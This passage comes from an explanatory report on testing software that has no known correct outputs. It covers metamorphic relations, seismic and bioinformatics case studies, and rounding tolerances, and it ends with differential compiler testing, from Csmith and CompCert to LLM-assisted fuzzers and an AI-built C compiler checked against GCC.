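where m is the number of mutants that the relations detected, c the number that crashes alone revealed, and o the number that the oracle detected. A score of 0 is no better than waiting for a crash, and a score of 1 matches the oracle.

| Program | Lines of code | Mutants | Valid relations | Score with all relations | Average number of relations needed for 0.9 |
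|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying a finite-state machine | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Set cover | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Some scores exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs exposed mutants that the oracle's random inputs had missed.

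Scores for single relations varied widely: 19 of the 99 scored at least 0.9, and 14 scored below 0.1. Students' full sets of relations for a program did better, with 30 of the 51 sets reaching 0.9 and 48 reaching at least 0.5. On average, combining the relations of three students was enough to reach 0.9 on every program.

These results are impressive for beginners, but a score of 1 means only that the relations did as well as 1,000 random inputs with known answers, not that they found every fault. Each mutant contained one small mechanical change, such as a different arithmetic operator, and the programs were short, with clear specifications. Liu and colleagues expect complicated systems to need more relations.

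### Why variety matters more than number

According to the study's abstract, "diverse" relations match the oracle, but the averages of three to six come from arbitrary subsets. To test diversity separately, Liu and colleagues asked four people experienced in metamorphic testing to group similar relations for each program. They then compared relations drawn from different groups with the same number drawn at random.

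Across all programs and assessors, the varied sets detected significantly more mutants, and their results fluctuated less. Both advantages were significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program. But when Liu and colleagues pooled the assessors, the higher detection rate was significant for only three of the five programs. They published the significance tests but not the size of the gain, so the experiment supports choosing varied relations but doesn't show how much that helps.

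The sine relations discussed earlier show why variety should help. The two that only compare the sizes of two outputs missed the program that doubles every output, and another of the same kind, such as sin(x + 2π) = sin x, would miss it too. The relation with squares caught the doubling because it holds only when the outputs have the right scale.

### When to stop, and which inputs to use

Testers often decide when to stop by measuring *coverage*, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Coverage doesn't measure how thoroughly they have checked the outputs. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion that counts relations too. The source inputs must satisfy an ordinary coverage criterion, and the tester must use each input with at least k different relations. The criterion sets a minimum number rather than a percentage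 of all possible relations because nobody can list every property a program should have.

In experiments with seven programs and five coverage criteria, test sets that scored higher on this measure usually detected more faults. Relations count as "different" here if they place different kinds of condition on the outputs. This only weakly guarantees variety, since "the outputs are equal" and "the outputs have opposite signs" are different conditions, but both miss the doubled sine.

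Testers usually choose source inputs at random, which can leave parts of the input range almost untested. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) divide the range into parts and choose inputs from each in proportion to its size. Their example tests a sine program that works in degrees, using a relation that needs two source inputs and three follow-up inputs. Each check therefore takes five runs, so 30 runs allow six checks, which need 12 source inputs. If the parts are −180° to −90°, −90° to 0° and 0° to 180°, the tester chooses three, three and six inputs from them.

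Zhou and colleagues proved that this method is never worse than random selection at detecting faults, however the tester divides the range. The reasoning is easiest to see for a relation with one source input. Suppose part i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the range, and a fraction θᵢ of its inputs violate the relation. Over the whole range, the violation rate is θ = Σpᵢθᵢ. The chance that n tests all miss the fault is

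- (1 − θ)ⁿ for random selection;
- the product of (1 − θᵢ)^(npᵢ) over all the parts for proportional selection.

The second number is never larger, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. Suppose 40% of the inputs in one half of the range violate the relation and none in the other half do. Two random tests then detect the fault 36% of the time, while one test in each half detects it 40% of the time. The advantage disappears if violations are equally common in both halves.

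In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with eight programs and 184 mutants, their method generally outperformed existing ways of choosing inputs, including adaptive random testing, which spreads the inputs apart. But better inputs cannot make up for a poor relation. The faulty Fourier program, for example, would satisfy the relation about its first measurement on every input.

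## What have the checks found in scientific software?

People write most simulations to find unknown answers, so scientists seldom have a correct output to test them against. Geophysicists, for example, process echoes from under the seabed because they cannot inspect the rock directly. In a magazine article recommending metamorphic testing to scientists, Kanewala and Chen add that a model of an uncertain process may have more than one acceptable output.

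*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) lists the usual substitutes for an oracle: a second program, special cases with an exact mathematical solution, experimental results and expert judgement. Experiments can be expensive. Checking one program that simulates light travelling through tissue would require a laser that emits a specific number of photons, a room with no other light, and a good camera. Experts can miss faults. Kanewala and Chen describe a program that works out the structure of large molecules from the way they scatter X-rays. Its developers had relied on experts to judge the outputs for selected inputs, but the experts could not tell that anything was wrong when testers showed them outputs from copies with deliberate faults.

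### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Companies that search for oil and gas record echoes of sound sent into the ground and use software to turn the recordings into a picture of the rock layers. In the early 1990s the companies developed this software in secrecy from their rivals, but much of it implemented the same published mathematics. They had therefore produced pseudo-oracles for one another without meaning to. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes how he and Roberts ran the same data through nine of these commercial packages. (The name covers two studies. The other scanned millions of lines of C and Fortran for misuse of the language, without running the programs.)

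Seismic processing is a chain of about 30 steps, each working on the previous step's output. Hatton and Roberts built their main sequence from 14 steps with published, unambiguous algorithms, and compared the packages' data after each step. They put 20 steps that involved proprietary methods on side branches, so that differences in method would not affect the main sequence. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting. A typical package had about 750,000 lines of code, and the experiment exercised roughly 150,000 of them. Every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

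The first step only converted the numbers from one format to another. The packages agreed there to the limit of their arithmetic, except for two subtle errors that the developers later confirmed. After that, agreement deteriorated:

| Stage of the main sequence | Approximate disagreement between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading and converting the data | 0.001% |
| Comparison point 4 | 8% |
| Points 6 to 10, with heavy computation | 30–100% |
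| After a step that compresses the data | 20% |
| Point 14, where geologists start interpreting the picture | 100% |

Differences became visible at about 5%. Hatton says agreement fell from six significant figures to one or two. That seems inconsistent with a final spread of 100%, which would make even the first figure unreliable. By either measure, the result was too poor for geologists, who relied on two or three figures for some of their deductions. Experienced geologists from other companies confirmed that the nine pictures could lead to different conclusions about where oil or gas might be. Hatton adds that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

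Some of the disagreement certainly came from faults. Throughout the data, packages had shifted the recordings by one or two time steps, which is what happens when a programmer miscounts positions in an array. Hatton and Roberts corrected these shifts before measuring the disagreement, so the figures in the table don't include them. They also reported several discrepancies to the packages' developers. Each time, the developers found a long-standing fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

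Hatton attributes the rest of the disagreement to faults, mainly by ruling out other causes. When engineers moved a single package to different computers and compilers, its results still agreed to four significant figures, so hardware and compilers could not explain a loss of four or five figures. But a package moved to another computer still does its calculations in much the same order, whereas two teams may solve the same equations in different ways. Seismic processing includes large systems of equations whose solutions are very sensitive to small errors, so rounding may have caused some of the disagreement without any programming mistake.

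The comparison also did little to show which package was right. One package performed poorly throughout, but otherwise the package furthest from the rest changed from step to step. A majority vote would not have been reliable either, because the results clustered in groups and separately written programs can share mistakes. Almost twenty years later, Hatton reported in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that each correction had brought the packages' results closer together, but that nobody could tell whether they were approaching the right answer. Even drilling a well would not settle it, because drilling disturbs the rock.

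In a 1994 summary reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), Hatton and Roberts reported that disagreement grows by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. This is a rough average, since the disagreement jumped at some steps and shrank at the compression step.

On the side branches, which used proprietary methods, disagreement was two to seven times worse. There, a difference may only mean that two companies chose different methods. The same difficulty arises in genetics, where programs list the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. In *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014) cite a comparison of several such programs on data from 15 people. Agreement was as low as 57.4% for changes to a single letter of DNA and 26.8% for inserted or deleted stretches.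 At most one of several conflicting lists can be right, but the percentages don't separate programming faults from weaknesses in the methods.

### Relations for gene networks and DNA fragments

Metamorphic testing doesn't require a second program. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) applied it to GNLab, a simulator of how genes switch each other on and off. The input is a network in which every link from one gene to another has a weight between −1 and 1. The weight is positive if the first gene stimulates the second and negative if the first represses the second.

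The testers wrote ten relations from their knowledge of gene networks. For example, two identical copies of a network side by side should each behave like the original, and adding an unconnected gene should leave the others unchanged. They tested each relation once on a random network, once on the gene network of yeast (477 genes) and once on that of the bacterium *E. coli* (1,306 genes). GNLab satisfied nine relations but violated the tenth, under which adding a link of weight 0 should change nothing.

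The cause was a formula. GNLab converts each weight w into a number K, the level that the first gene must reach to have half its full effect on the second:

K = 2000 − 1950|w|.

A strong link should have a small K, and it does: K is 50 when w is 1. But when w is 0, K is 2000, which is large but still allows some influence. With GNLab's default settings, an unregulated gene settles at a level of 1000. Its effect through a link of weight 0 is then

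1000⁴ / (1000⁴ + 2000⁴) = 1/17,

so a link that should do nothing changes the other gene's production by about 6%. The developer had deliberately chosen this formula and the code computed it correctly. A test based on the formula would have passed.

The second program, SeqMap, takes short fragments of DNA, called *reads*, and finds where they fit in a genome, allowing a limited number of mismatches. A tester can easily check that a read fits where SeqMap puts it, but it is hard to check that SeqMap has found every place the read fits. Chen, Ho and colleagues tested SeqMap with nine relations. For example, if the tester reverses the genome and all the reads, the same reads should still fit. If the tester attaches some of the reads to the end of the genome, SeqMap should find each of them there. SeqMap satisfied all nine relations on five random data sets.

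Giannoulatou and colleagues later tested three widely used programs of the same kind, BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, on simulated reads and on real data from one person. One of their nine relations was that shuffling the reads in the input file should not change where the program places each read. Bowtie and Bowtie2 passed, but BWA failed on every data set.

The order of the reads affects BWA's results because some reads fit equally well in several places. BWA picks one of the places using a list of random numbers that is the same in every run. Running BWA twice on the same file therefore gives identical results, and a user could easily conclude that the results don't depend on chance. But if shuffling moves the third read to the front, BWA uses the first random number for it instead of the third and may put it somewhere else. Bowtie and Bowtie2 make the choice from the content of the read itself,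 including its quality scores, so the order doesn't matter. Using the quality scores also made them violate another relation, that raising the scores should leave the positions unchanged.

Under this report's definition, the violation is arguably a false alarm rather than a fault in BWA, because each position BWA reports is a legitimate choice. It still mattered to users, because shuffling the reads changed the number of genetic differences that a later program found. Removing the reads that BWA had marked as fitting several places was not enough to prevent this, so Giannoulatou and colleagues had to set a stricter quality threshold.

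Two other relations failed for all three programs, this time because the testers were mistaken. They had assumed that extending each read by 20 letters of the reference genome would not change its position, but if the read contained errors, the extra letters could make another position fit better. They had also reversed the reads in a way that destroyed the pairing the programs rely on. Giannoulatou and colleagues concluded that both properties might be desirable but were not necessary.

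The size of the data also mattered. When the testers removed half the reads from a set of 1,000, BWA placed the remaining reads as before, but with sets of 10,000 or more it did not. A tester who used only the small set to save time would have missed the violation.

### When the tester is unsure of the relation

Experts may be unsure in advance which relations a complicated model should satisfy. In a talk on testing the US Environmental Protection Agency's Storm Water Management Model, Niu describes running repeated simulations while keeping even competing relations under consideration. The pattern of results may point to a bug, a mismatch or a constraint. This approach suits a model whose developers are still learning how it behaves, but a violation is only a reason to investigate, since at least one of two conflicting relations must be wrong.

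Physical symmetries are a more reliable source of relations. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes a relation as f(g(X)) = h(f(X)), meaning that changing the input by g should change the output by h. If g produces the mirror image of an ocean basin, h should produce the mirror image of the currents. Even this relation is easy to get wrong, because the mirror image of a rotating planet rotates the other way, so a tester who reflected the basin but not the rotation would get a false alarm. The paper describes work in progress on using machine learning to find such relations, with a reward for relations unlike those already found. *Model Assisted Refinement of Metamorphic Relations for Scientific Software* (2025) proposes developing relations by abstraction and refinement, a technique from formal methods. It is a vision paper,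 so the idea still needs evidence.

### Real faults and inserted faults

A relation that exposes an unknown fault in working software has proved useful at least once. Studies with mutants give a detection rate, but the rate depends on what sort of faults the researchers insert. Kanewala and Chen review three further studies that illustrate the difference:

- **Epidemics.** Pullum and Ozmen tested two models of how a disease spreads, both calibrated with data from the 1918 influenza outbreak. One model used equations for the whole population and the other simulated individuals. Their 11 relations described how the output should respond to changes in the model's parameters. They found one real error, in the part of the individual-based model that produces its output.
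- **Light in tissue.** Ding and Hu used five relations on the photon simulation. One relation exposed real faults, which they corrected. They then inserted faults into 150 copies and detected 135.
- **X-ray scattering.** Kanewala and colleagues tested three functions of the molecular program with relations that a classifier had predicted from the code. They found no real faults, but detected 191 of 212 mutants.

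| Software | Relations | Previously unknown problems | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNLab | 10 | A wrong formula for links of weight 0 | 9 of 9 |
| SeqMap | 9 | None | 3 of 3 |
| BWA, Bowtie, Bowtie2 | 9 | BWA's results depend on the order of the reads | Not tried |
| Epidemic models | 11 | One output error | Not tried |
| Light in tissue | 5 | Faults exposed by one relation | 135 of 150 |
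| X-ray scattering | Predicted from code | None | 191 of 212 |

The perfect scores in the table are weaker than they look. Chen, Ho and colleagues generated 25 mutants of GNLab and 20 of SeqMap, but most did not affect the functions under test, which left nine for GNLab and three for SeqMap. The original GNLab and all nine of its mutants violated the relation about links of weight 0, so that relation alone cannot distinguish a mutant from the original, yet it accounts for 25 of the 76 violations in the published results. The four relations about adding or deleting genes detected nothing.

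The mutants may also differ from the mistakes that scientists make. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary mutants, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, with mutants designed to break a scientific property. A designed mutant might violate a conservation law or change how a simulated quantity develops over time. They made 292 designed mutants of 12 small programs, and only 5.14% overlapped with the 1,250 ordinary ones. Three of the five types of designed fault didn't occur among the ordinary mutants.

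These designed faults were also hard to detect. Relations aimed at the right type of fault scored 0.275 on average, where 1 means detecting every mutant, and other relations scored 0.061. This advantage was below the threshold that Li, Yang and colleagues had set in advance for calling it large. The programs were each under 2 kilobytes of code with a single number as output, so the scores don't carry over directly to a full simulation. Still, they are a reason not to read the 90% detection rates above as the chance of catching a real scientific mistake.

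### Rounding and tolerance

Most scientific programs store numbers to about 7 or 16 significant figures and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 16-figure arithmetic, called *double precision*, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Both results are correct under the rules of computer arithmetic, but a check that requires exact equality would report a violation.

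It is easy to write such a check by accident. Kanewala and Chen illustrate metamorphic testing with a program that multiplies two matrices, A and B. Their relation splits B into B₁ + B₂ and requires that

A × B = A × B₁ + A × B₂.

Their worked example uses whole numbers, and both sides agree exactly. But their test script fills B₁ with random decimals and checks whether the two sides are equal without allowing for rounding, so a correct program could fail the test.

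The remedy is a *tolerance*, a limit below which the tester ignores a difference. Another of their examples, a program that averages two million numbers, shows how the limit should be set. Rearranging the numbers should not change the average. Suppose all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and a faulty program leaves out the last one. Rearranging the list changes which number it omits, but this alters the average by at most 0.0000005 (1 divided by 2 million).

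With a tolerance of 0.000001, the check always misses the fault. In double precision the tester can safely use a tolerance of 0.000000001, because rounding errors in a sum of this length stay below it. The check then catches the fault in more than 99% of runs, missing it only when the two omitted numbers are almost equal. In 7-figure arithmetic (*single precision*), which the seismic packages used, no tolerance works well. A program that simply adds the numbers one after another would typically make rounding errors of around 0.00001, about twenty times the largest effect of the fault. Any tolerance small enough to expose the fault would therefore also reject nearly every run of a correct program.

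Li, Yang and colleagues point out that, even apart from rounding, a correct program may violate a law of the continuous mathematics because a computer has to work in discrete steps. For example, a frictionless spring should conserve its energy. The simplest way to simulate it, Euler's method, updates position and speed at short intervals of length h as if neither changed in between. In suitable units, each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.01, a correctly programmed simulation gains 10.5% in energy over 1,000 steps.

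A tolerance of 11% would prevent the false alarm but would also hide many real faults. The tester can instead use a relation between the error and h. If the tester halves h and doubles the number of steps, the run covers the same period and the energy gain should fall by about half, to 5.1%. If a coding mistake adds energy to the spring at a fixed rate, that part of the gain will not shrink with h, so the relation can expose it.

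### Chaotic models and ensembles

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow until they are as large as the quantities themselves. The two sums above differ by 2⁻⁵³, or about 0.0000000000000001. If this difference doubled at every step, it would reach 1 after 53 steps. Changing the compiler or the number of processors can change the order of additions, which then changes the weather on every later day of a long simulation. No tolerance on the individual values would help, because two correct runs eventually differ as much as the weather on two random days.

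Climate modellers therefore compare statistics. They run an accepted version of the model many times, each time altering the starting temperatures by about the size of a rounding error, and call this collection of runs an *ensemble*. The weather differs between the runs, but quantities such as the average temperature over a year vary only within a range. If a run of the new version falls within that range, the modellers accept that the change to the code or computer hasn't altered the simulated climate.

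The ensemble shows how much variation to expect, but the modellers still have to choose how far a value can be from the mean before they reject it. Suppose they compare 100 independent quantities, each following a bell curve. With a limit of two standard deviations, a correct run will have about five rejected quantities. With a limit of three, about three-quarters of correct runs will have none. But the wider limit also makes faults harder to detect. If a fault shifts one quantity by two standard deviations, the chance that this quantity is rejected falls from 50% to 16%.

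Averaging several runs of the new version makes the same shift easier to detect. With nine independent runs, the random variation in the average is a third as large, so a shift of two standard deviations for a single run is six for the average. The extra runs take more computing time, and *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, notes that many scientific programs already take too long to run for developers to use large numbers of tests. An ensemble shows only whether the simulated climate has changed, so it cannot reveal faults that were already in the accepted version.

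### Correct code for a wrong model

Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification suits its purpose. GNLab's code computed the developer's formula correctly, so the fault was in the model. If a second team had written a simulator from the same formula, the two programs' outputs would have matched and differential testing would have missed the problem. The metamorphic relation exposed it because Chen, Ho and colleagues had derived the relation from biology rather than from the formula.

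That worked because they already knew that a link of weight 0 should do nothing. If scientists wrongly believe an assumption behind the model, the relations they test will probably depend on it too. Suppose an epidemic model assumes that people who recover stay immune for life, when they actually lose immunity after a year. Raising the infection rate in the model would still increase the number of people infected, as it should, and nine separate programs for the same equations could still give identical results. The scientists would need data from real outbreaks to discover that the model misses later waves.

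Comparing a model with data can hide a coding fault, because modellers often adjust the parameters until the output fits. If a programmer's mistake halves the effect of the infection rate, fitting the model to an old outbreak will produce a rate twice the true value, and the simulated epidemic will match the records. The model will also pass any metamorphic test that checks only whether infections rise or fall as expected. The mistake would do harm later, when someone entered a measured infection rate for a new disease.

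## How do rival compilers expose each other's bugs?

A scientist who gets a strange result from a simulation will usually suspect the model or the code before the compiler. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, written in a language such as C, into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also *optimise* the code, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space without changing what it does. A bug can make the compiler crash, which the programmer will notice, or cause a *miscompilation*, in which the compiler silently turns a valid program into code that does the wrong thing.

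The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a three-line function. The function sets x to 1 and y to 255, then returns whether x is greater than y. The compiled code returned "yes", even with optimisation turned off. A programmer couldn't find the mistake by rereading the source code, because the source code was correct. In a large program, the wrong value might cause no visible trouble until much later, in a different part of the code.

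C compilers suit differential testing better than the seismic packages did. Many teams have written them, and every compiler is supposed to follow the same published standard. Arithmetic on whole numbers is also exact, so the tester can treat a difference in even one digit as a sign of a bug.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) named the method. At the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman and his colleagues generated random C source code, gave it to several compilers, and looked for crashes, endless loops and differing outputs. They used computer time to save human effort, since even a few disagreements in a million tests would keep the developers busy.

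The testers generated source code at seven levels of quality. At the lowest level, it was a string of random characters, which rarely tested more than the part of the compiler that splits text into words. At a higher level, the code had correct grammar, and one compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. At the top levels, most programs compiled and ran, so the testers could compare their output across compilers. One test with 10,000 nested parentheses brought down the server that everyone was using.

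### How Csmith works

The best-known tool of this kind is Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A test takes four steps:

1. Csmith generates a random C program. At each point it picks one of the constructs that the grammar allows there, such as an assignment, a loop or a call to another function.
2. It ends the program with code that combines the final values of the global variables into one number, a *checksum*, and prints it.
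3. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and runs each result. It needs a time limit, because about 10% of the programs apparently never finish.
4. The script compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority points to the suspect.

Nobody knows the right checksum in advance, and Csmith does not compute it. Most of the compilers could in principle agree on a wrong one, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output.

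When Yang and colleagues tested compilers with programs of different sizes for 24 hours per size, long programs averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes. They suggest that long programs combine more language features and reduce the share of testing time spent starting the compiler.

### Giving every program one meaning

The C standard doesn't fix the result of every program that a compiler will accept. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, have *undefined behaviour*, which means the standard sets no requirements at all. Others have *unspecified behaviour*, which means the compiler can choose among several results and doesn't have to choose the same one each time. The 1999 standard, C99, has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. If a random program depends on any of them, correct compilers can produce different results.

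*CSMITHEDGE* (Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson) gives the example of a function that prints "Overflow!" if x · x is less than 0. If x is 1,000,000, its square is a trillion, which doesn't fit in a 32-bit integer. The processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which stand for −727,379,968, so the function prints the message. But overflow in signed arithmetic is undefined, so an optimising compiler may assume a square is never negative and delete the test. GCC 7.5.0 and LLVM 11, the other major open-source compiler, both produced code that printed the message without optimisation and printed nothing at the higher optimisation levels. A differential test would report this difference as a bug, but that would be a false alarm, because the standard allows both outputs.

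Much of the work in building Csmith went into preventing such false alarms. Csmith replaces each risky arithmetic operation with a small function that first checks the operands. If a ∘ b would be undefined, the function returns a; otherwise it returns a ∘ b. In the example, it would return 1,000,000 instead of the square, so every correct compiler would produce a program that prints nothing. Csmith can also keep an array position in bounds by dividing it by the array's length and using the remainder.

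To avoid unspecified behaviour, Csmith instead tracks which variables each piece of code may read or change. When a C program calls a function with two arguments, for example, the compiler may evaluate either one first. If evaluating one argument changes a variable that the other reads, the result depends on the order. When a new piece of code would conflict with existing code in this way, Csmith discards it and tries again.

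C99 also has 114 kinds of *implementation-defined* behaviour, such as how many bits an ordinary integer has. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to avoid all of these and still generate realistic programs. They compared compilers only within groups that make the same choices, so they didn't compare results from a desktop PC compiler with those from a 16-bit microcontroller compiler.

McKeeman's team knew about the problem, but their tool looked for undefined behaviour only after two outputs differed. It then regenerated the program with checks around the arithmetic and discarded the test if a check failed. According to Yang and colleagues, the tool covered only a small part of the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour.

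### What Csmith found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which means a bug must be fixed before the next release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. The five commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

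The bug counts are a poor guide to which compiler was best. The commercial vendors did not welcome the reports, so Yang and colleagues usually reported a few bugs and moved on. LLVM's developers often fixed a bug within hours, so the team could look for the next one.

Csmith found these bugs even though its programs ran little compiler code that the developers' own tests didn't already run. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's test suite raised the share of GCC's lines that the tests ran from 75.13% to 75.58%. For Clang, the part of LLVM that reads C, the share rose from 74.54% to 74.69%.

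One of the LLVM bugs shows how a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. The condition "x = c₁ or x < c₂" simplifies to "x < c₂" if c₁ is less than c₂. A version of LLVM applied this rule to "x = 0 or x < −3", where it isn't valid, and the simplified condition gave the wrong answer for x = 0. LLVM checked that c₁ was less than c₂ before simplifying, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. A test with two positive constants would run the same check and get the right result. The most common cause of the bugs Yang and colleagues found was a faulty check of whether an optimisation was safe.

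They also ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers. The rate of wrong results in LLVM fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Part of that improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had exposed, so the rate for programs unlike Csmith's may have fallen less.

### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote a computer-checked proof that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Yang and colleagues tested it too, and at first they found miscompilations. One function returned whether −1 ≤ (1 && x). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. The code used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, which treated −1 as the largest possible value.

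This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. The main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated instructions with numbers that were too big, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The proof relied on the incomplete description, so it could not have prevented these two bugs.

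In early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no miscompilation, after about six CPU-years of trying (one processor running for six years). In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found none of the optimiser bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. This is good evidence for CompCert's proof, since the bugs appeared in parts the proof didn't cover. However, CompCert lacked some features of C, and few compiler developers had the skills to extend it.

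### From a disagreement to a confirmed bug

A disagreement over a random program thousands of lines long is of little use to a compiler developer, so the tester has to shrink the program before reporting it. McKeeman's tool did this with 23 simplifications, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. It tried them one at a time, kept a change only if the program still triggered the problem, and stopped when a full round changed nothing. The tool typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

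Shrinking a test program can bring back undefined behaviour. Suppose a program sets n to 0 and later adds to it. If the tool deletes the line that sets n, the outputs may still differ, so the tool keeps the deletion. But the outputs now differ because n has no defined starting value, so the shortened program is not evidence of a compiler bug. In 2011, Yang and colleagues found that every existing reduction tool for C had this weakness, so they relied on compiler warnings, run-time checks and reduction by hand. Testers now use tools such as C-Reduce for much of this work.

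The majority vote suggests which compiler is wrong, but confirming it depends on the C standard. Someone has to read the short program, work out what the standard requires it to print, and convince the compiler's developers. If they agree and their fix makes the disagreement disappear, there is little doubt that the compiler was wrong. The seismic testers and the geneticists had no comparable document that defined the right output.

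Testers also have to sort out duplicates, because a random generator will keep triggering the same bug until someone fixes it. Error messages often help tell crash bugs apart. For miscompilations, Yang and colleagues knew of no automatic way to match failing programs to bugs, so they reported error rates instead of bug counts for their million-program experiment.

Developers may not want the reports. McKeeman heard objections such as "Nobody would do that", and he conceded that a team with a long list of customer complaints has little use for a tool that adds to it. He recommended the method for software that already had few known bugs. As evidence that the bugs matter, Yang and colleagues cited eight miscompilations that application developers later ran into and reported independently. That count is a minimum because it includes only later reports that a compiler developer had marked as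 duplicates.

### When a generator stops finding bugs

*Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) reports that Csmith had found over 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM. That success eventually left few bugs that Csmith could find. In July 2019, Regehr, one of its creators, wrote that he had run a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation. But the compilers still had bugs that Csmith's programs could not trigger. Other techniques had found many more in GCC and LLVM after Csmith seemed to have run out, according to Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020).

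Csmith missed some bugs partly because of its precautions against false alarms. It wraps every arithmetic operation in a safety check, which prevents some optimisations from being applied, so faults in them go undetected. Even-Mendoza and colleagues built a version of Csmith that relaxes some of its restrictions at random. If a program's outputs differ, other tools check it for undefined behaviour, and the testers discard it if they find any. This version made about 215 usable programs an hour, against 346 for the original, but it found seven miscompilations in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with Csmith had missed.

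A new generator can reach other parts of the compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr rebuilt their generator YARPGen to target loops, and it found 122 bugs (*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*).

Language models can also write test programs, but early attempts found mostly shallow bugs. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) report that only 37% of the C programs from one tool, Fuzz4All, were valid, and that they averaged 18 lines. Neither Fuzz4All nor a similar tool, WhiteFox, found any miscompilations in C compilers. Language models are also slow. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2025) found that Csmith on an ordinary processor produced nearly a hundred times as many programs as language models on a powerful graphics chip.

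Ni and Li avoided both problems by using the model only once, to prepare building blocks. They had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, rewrite functions from real software such as Linux so that each took numbers and returned a number. They ran the rewritten functions on random inputs, recorded the outputs, and kept only the functions and inputs that showed no undefined behaviour. This gave them 553,246 functions for $394.

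An ordinary program called LegoFuzz then joins the functions. Suppose one function tests whether x > 10, and another doubles its input. LegoFuzz can replace the 10 with a call that doubles 5. The meaning stays the same, but the compiler now has to handle a dependency between the two functions. The functions exposed no bugs on their own, but after LegoFuzz combined them, Ni and Li reported 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations. Eight of the 66 duplicated other people's reports, and the developers had fixed 56. One GCC miscompilation came from code dating back to at least 2006, so the bug had gone undetected through years of testing with Csmith.

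Testers can compare the size of compiled programs as well as their output. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using Large Language Models* describes a tool of fewer than 150 lines that looks for cases where a compiler has produced a correct but needlessly large program. It led to 24 bug reports.

In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes having coding agents write an entire random tester for ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for its graphics chips, without reading any of the code himself. Within about ten days he had some 80 programs that ptxas miscompiled, though several probably share a cause. He then had agents look for bugs by reading LLVM's source code. They reported one every few minutes, including a serious one that random testing would have struggled to find. But the agents were sometimes wrong about what counted as a bug, whereas each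 program from the random tester demonstrated a miscompilation that anyone could reproduce.

### GCC as the reference for an AI-written compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic had 16 copies of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 work together to write a C compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

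The agents had made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to share out, but building the Linux kernel is a single large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files built by Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then each work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

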